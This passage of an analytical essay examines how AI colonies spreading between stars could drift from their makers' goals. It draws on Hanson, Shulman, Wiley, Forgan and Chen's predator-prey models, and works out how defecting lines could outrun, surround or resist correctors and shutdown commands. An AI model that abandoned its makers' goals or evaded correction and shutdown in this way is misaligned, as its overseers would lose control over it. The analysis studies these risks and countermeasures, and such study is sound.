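years after the last, and the front moves at an average speed of *x*/*T*. Each colony leaves an average of *N*/*A* successors. If that number is above 1, some colonies can leave a little earlier or fly a little farther and still replace themselves. Their descendants pull ahead, claim the empty stars and become the new front. This continues until no surplus is left to trade for speed. The colonists at the front are then those with the highest *x*/*T* that still keeps *N*/*A* at 1, which means that on average one ship from each colony survives to found another.

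The shortest stay therefore doesn't always win. Suppose that one ship in 1,000 survives a flight of 10 light years, and that a new colony can build one ship immediately and doubles its capacity every five years. After 50 years it can launch 1,024 ships, of which about one survives. Defectors that leave after 40 years can launch only 256, so on average their line shrinks by a factor of four with each founding. Colonists that stay for 60 years leave about four successors each, but each hop takes them ten years longer than it would with a 50-year stay.

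Hanson's colonists would also put far more resources into each ship to make it tougher. If the risk per light year is constant, halving it raises the odds of survival from one in a trillion to one in a million, so a colony would accept ships that take up to a million times as many resources. In the example of one survivor in 1,000, it would accept up to 32 times as many. With a constant risk, colonists at the front also wait to launch until their local growth starts to slow. While growth is steady, a longer stay provides the resources for a longer flight, and the time lost in stopping is then a smaller part of the journey. Under fairly general conditions, a colony puts all its resources into growth and then uses almost all of them to launch ships at a single time.

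Colonies that fall behind the front stay longer before they launch. Hanson assumes they keep the values of their ancestors at the front, so they try to catch up instead of building anything lasting. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. A slow project like a large telescope would never get built, even around stars that the front passed long ago.

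Ships in Hanson's model fly much farther than the distance between neighbouring stars, so the example with 10-light-year hops probably overstates the benefit of a short stay there. If each flight covers 100 light years at half light speed, a hop takes faithful colonies 300 years and defectors 250, and the defectors' lead in speed falls from 71 percent to 20 percent.

Hanson also admits that slower colonists with different values could follow the first wave and use what it left behind. A second wave at 79 percent of the first wave's speed would cover about half as much volume in the same time. Faithful colonies in the 10-light-year example move at 58 percent of the defectors' speed, so they would cover about 20 percent of the defectors' volume.

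### Whether speed selects between goals

Carl Shulman's *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012) imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with happy lives, and the "Locusts" care only about expanding as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the two would be almost equally competitive, because the Eudaimonians can also expand at nearly the maximum speed. They can pursue their goal in each system after using it to expand further. An equal split of the accessible universe could then be half as good, by the Eudaimonians' standards, as having all of it.

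Hanson and Shulman can agree that fast colonists win the race for empty stars. They differ over whether selection for fast behaviour also selects for the goals behind it. Hanson expects colonists at the front to come to value mainly what keeps them there, and their descendants to keep those values after the front has passed. Shulman thinks patient colonists can choose to expand fast in order to serve almost any goal. If so, faithful colonies in the telescope settlement would launch ships after 50 years, as the defectors do, and then build their telescopes, only a few decades later than they otherwise would.

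Faithful colonies might still be slightly slower, because they want to keep some material that defectors would burn as fuel. The cost of being slower depends on how far the faster line spreads sideways. To stay just ahead of a slower front, a line that travels *k* times as fast needs only part of its speed to move outward, and it can use the rest to move along the edge. While the slower front grows from radius *R* to radius *r*, the faster line extends in every direction from its starting point through an angle of

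√(k² − 1) · ln(r/R)

radians, as seen from the founding system. The table applies this to a single defecting colony that appears when the faithful front is 100 light years out, and gives the result when that front reaches 1,000. It is an illustrative calculation that ignores capture and treats the front as a smooth sphere.

| Defectors' lead in speed | Share of directions in which they have cut off the faithful front |
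|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2.6 percent |
| 10 percent | 25 percent |
| 71 percent | 100 percent |

With the 71 percent lead of the original example, the defectors completely surround the faithful colonies by the time the faithful front is about 950 light years out. With a 1 percent lead, they hardly matter at that distance, but they would hold about 28 percent of the front if the expansion continued across the Galaxy's disc to 50,000 light years.

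Shulman's argument is therefore strongest if the last bit of speed takes a lot of material. If going 1 percent faster meant burning half the material in every system, faithful colonies would do better to go slower and lose some of the stars. But if any colony can go much faster by burning most of a system, faithful colonies must choose between burning material they want to use and losing the race to settle new systems.

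The argument is also weak because the goal has to survive a long time without use. Only copies that stay behind the front build telescopes, so after 1,000 foundings, a copy at the front may descend from a line in which nobody has ever built one. If a colony loses the goal of building telescopes but still launches on schedule, it behaves exactly like neighbours that kept the goal, so it has no advantage or disadvantage in the race. Exact copying from an archive could preserve the goal. GPT-4o mini's drift after 16 steps of a temporary task suggests that a long one is risky without that protection.

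### Defectors that ride the front by chance

A type with no advantage can still spread over a large territory if it happens to be at the front of an expansion. Biologists call this *surfing*. Hallatschek and colleagues demonstrated the underlying process in 2007 with two strains of bacteria that differed in colour but grew equally well. They put a drop of the mixture on a plate and let the colony expand. The middle stayed mixed, but the outer part separated into sectors of a single colour, because only the few cells at the edge left descendants farther out.

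A chain of star colonies would have even fewer ancestors at each step. As a ship may carry copies of only one master file, each colony can start out uniform. Suppose each founding has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using a defector, and nothing later corrects the mistake. The chance that a chain of *n* foundings includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n.

The risk of at least one bad founding is 9.5 percent over 1,000 foundings, which cover 10,000 light years in hops of 10 light years. It rises to 63 percent over the 10,000 foundings needed to cross the Galaxy. With hops of 100 light years, crossing the Galaxy takes only 1,000 foundings, so the risk is again 9.5 percent if longer flights don't make a bad founding more likely.

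The defecting systems would lie close together, because a single bad founding near the start of the expansion affects every system descended from it. If 9.5 percent of the systems 10,000 light years out are defecting on average, one settlement could have a whole region of defectors and another could have none.

Surfing can also spread types that are harmful to their carriers. Gilbert, Peischl and Excoffier (2018), in *Mutation load dynamics during environmentally-driven range shifts*, simulated a species spreading along a line of 300 populations. The populations at the front are small, so selection there is weak and harmful mutations accumulate. When migration into new territory depended on fitness, these mutations slowed the expansion from about 0.26 populations per generation to about 0.18. A colony with faulty shipyards would similarly fall behind and lose its place to healthier neighbours.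 A colony whose goals had changed but whose shipyards still worked would not fall behind for this reason.

After an expansion ended, the simulated species gradually recovered, partly because migrants brought healthy variants from the older populations to the edge. Recovery was much weaker when habitat disappeared behind the advancing front, because no healthy core remained. Star colonies would also lack a healthy core if they spent almost everything on launching, as Hanson predicts. Gilbert and colleagues also found that fitness kept falling after the expansion if the organisms couldn't exchange genes. Software copies reproduce without mating, so the same could happen to them unless damaged copies were replaced from an intact archive.

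Slower expansion gives selection more time to remove harmful types, but it also gives new ones more time to appear. In the runs where the habitat moved, the species lost the most fitness per unit of distance at an intermediate speed, about one new population every 20 generations. It lost none when it advanced slowly enough, at about one every 60 generations. A settlement's planners therefore couldn't assume that expanding more slowly would always make it safer.

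An expansion can also favour cooperation. Datta and colleagues showed this in 2013 with yeast like that in the MIT experiment, where defectors live off the sugar that cooperators release from sucrose. They let mixed populations spread along a row of wells, with cells moving between neighbouring wells. Cooperators became more common at the front, and they could outrun a wave of defectors advancing behind them. Few cells have reached the outermost wells, so defectors there find little sugar released by others.

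This favors work that helps a colony grow, such as repairing the power station, but not work on telescopes. Even repairs are safe only if neglecting them stops a colony from launching ships. Defectors that drain a colony could still spread faster at the front if they finished their ships first, as in the earlier model.

### Rules that limit the expansion

The makers could shorten the chains by limiting the number of generations. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) recommends such a limit for self-replicating probes, similar to the limit on how often a normal human cell can divide, along with several layers of error detection and correction. If every line had to stop after 100 foundings, the chance of a defector in a chain would fall from 9.5 percent to about 1 percent.

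Such a limit gives an advantage to any line whose counter fails. With hops of 10 light years, the colonies that obey the limit stop 1,000 light years from home and leave all the stars beyond unsettled. A line that continues past that distance has no competition there, even if it is slow and badly run.

Simulations in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) suggest that a stopped expansion can easily restart. Wiley began with a model by Geoffrey Landis in which each new colony has a one-in-three chance of being the kind that founds others. With six neighbours per colony, the expansion soon stops because the colonies that found others are all surrounded by colonies that don't. When Wiley gave every colony a 1 percent chance of changing kind at each step, the expansion continued until it reached every site. Colony death could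 have the same effect by opening gaps in the surrounding shell. A rule against expansion therefore holds only while every colony on the boundary obeys it, and all later colonies descend from those that break it.

### The debate about mutated probes

Writers on the search for extraterrestrial life have argued about a similar problem since the 1980s. If one civilisation had launched self-replicating probes, they should have filled the Galaxy long ago, yet nobody has seen any. Sagan and Newman proposed in 1983 that wise civilisations never build such probes, because a mutated line might consume everything in its path. The physicist Frank Tipler had already argued that engineers could make any damaged copy unable to function.

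Wiley supports Tipler with a comparison to cancer. Filling the Galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, one for each star. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. He concludes that even without good engineering, the risk for the whole Galaxy should be about 100,000 times smaller than one person's risk of cancer.

Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, reject the comparison between probes and cells, because one probe probably has many parts that each correspond to a cell, as well as complex software. They still agree with Wiley that mutation wouldn't deter every civilisation. The count of replications is also far too low for AI colonies. If each of 100 billion systems held a million copies, replacing them all once would take ten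 times as many replications as there are cell divisions in a human life.

Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that mutated probes might become predators that consume other probes for parts, which could keep the total number low. Forgan tested this in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019), using the Lotka-Volterra equations, the standard model of predators and prey. He placed both kinds of probe in a network of 500 stars and let them travel between neighbouring stars. Prey multiplied up to a limit set by local resources, and predators multiplied only by consuming prey.

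Both predator and prey probes survived in Forgan's model. When conditions were the same at every star, the populations rose and fell with a period of about nine million years before settling down. When the prey's growth rate varied between stars, the oscillations continued. With Forgan's standard values, the equations for a single isolated star settle at about 1,000 prey, or 5 percent of what its resources could support, and about 430 predators. Predators greatly reduced the number of prey, which were the original probes, but enough remained that it was still puzzling that we have not seen any.

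Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, changed one assumption and got a very different result. A mutated probe that attacks others can presumably still mine asteroids, so it doesn't starve when prey run out. With *x* for the number of original probes and *y* for the number of predators, their equations are

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx.

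Originals multiply at rate α, predators consume them at a rate set by β, and mutation turns them into predators at rate *B*. Predators gain from each encounter at a rate set by δ and die at rate γ. The new term, *Ay*, is their growth on ordinary resources. If *A* is larger than γ, predators keep multiplying even without prey. Once *y* exceeds (α − *B*)/β, the originals lose probes faster than they make them and go extinct. This happens even if mutation occurred only once and *B* is zero afterward. The two kinds can coexist in this model if predators can't live without prey.

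According to Ellery's review, predator and prey numbers would oscillate and self-replicating probes wouldn't die out. The oscillation fits Forgan's assumptions. In the model that Chen and colleagues prefer, probes also survive, but all the survivors are of the mutated kind. Which kind survives doesn't matter for explaining why no one on Earth has seen a probe, but losing every unmutated probe would be a complete failure for the makers of an AI settlement.

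Chen and colleagues want as many probes as possible, whether or not these resemble the originals. They therefore advise against a "kill" code that stops a probe from gathering resources once it no longer recognises the others as its own kind. If the code partly failed, it might produce predators that depend on the original probes, and the total number of probes would stop growing exponentially. Makers who cared about the founding goal would have good reason to include the code and accept a smaller population to stop a mutated line.

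Defectors in an AI colony could normally live on the same energy and material as faithful copies, so the model by Chen and colleagues fits them better than Forgan's. But Chen's model treats all probes as one mixed population with no distance between them, which is reasonable inside one star system but leaves out the possibility of escape.

### Chasing a front

Wiley argues that predators couldn't catch most of the original probes. Probes can meet only inside star systems, because chasing one between stars is impractical. The original probes spread outward at full speed and stop only to replicate. Predators with the same engines must also stop to replicate, so they never close the gap. Predators that replicated less often could catch up, but only in one direction, while the rest of the front moved away. They could still leave a "shadow", a region beyond them that the original probes don't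 reach. If predators arose independently on all sides, they could enclose the expansion.

The same reasoning applies to correctors who follow a defector front. Suppose the defectors advance at one-seventh of light speed, as in the first example, and the correctors set out along the same route 1,000 years later with the same pauses. They stay about 143 light years behind for as long as the front keeps moving.

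Correctors could still retake the colonies that the front leaves behind. Nicholson and Forgan point out that probes which remain in explored systems are open to predators, and the same is true of defectors that have settled. The correctors might then confine the defectors to a moving band 143 light years wide. But Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, expects that a moderately developed colony could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would need, although destroying it with long-distance weapons might be feasible. The newest colonies have the weakest defences, but they are at the front, where they are hardest to reach.

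Correctors can catch a front whose ships are at least as fast as their own if they don't stop to copy themselves along the way. Suppose defectors take over the front 1,000 light years from the founding system, and a faithful neighbour reports it at once. The report arrives 1,000 years later, and the founding system sends a ship that flies at half light speed without stopping. The ship reaches the defector front 1,600 light years out, 4,200 years after the defection. A shutdown command sent by radio instead would reach the front at about 1,330 light years, about 2,330 years after the defection.

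Wiley's point about direction implies that one ship can stop only one colony. At 1,600 light years, a front one hop deep would hold very roughly 200,000 star systems. If defectors held a tenth of them, the correctors would need about 20,000 ships, each able to defeat a young colony. Any colony they missed could restart the front.

Even slow correctors catch up with the defectors if the front stops, for instance at the edge of the Galaxy or at a gap too wide for the defectors' ships. Wiley accepts that in a finite galaxy, perfectly lethal predators would eventually eliminate defenceless prey. But defectors that had stopped expanding could defend themselves by building weapons with the resources they had been using for ships.

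Pursuit is also unnecessary where faithful colonies lie ahead of the defectors. A radio warning reaches those colonies before the defectors' ships do, so the defectors would have to capture occupied systems without surprise. This does not apply at the front, where there are no colonies ahead to warn.

Faithful colonies elsewhere on the front can respond by speeding up. Suppose the faithful front is 100 light years from the centre when one of its colonies defects and begins launching after 50 years instead of 100. The news crosses the settlement in 200 years, during which the defectors gain only about 12 light years. If the other colonies then shorten their own stays to 50 years, the defectors are no longer faster and can't surround them. Faithful colonies could therefore take their time building telescopes and speed up only when another colony did, provided they kept enough shipyards ready.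 This defence depends on seeing the defectors move faster, so it wouldn't work against a line that changed its goal but kept to the usual schedule.
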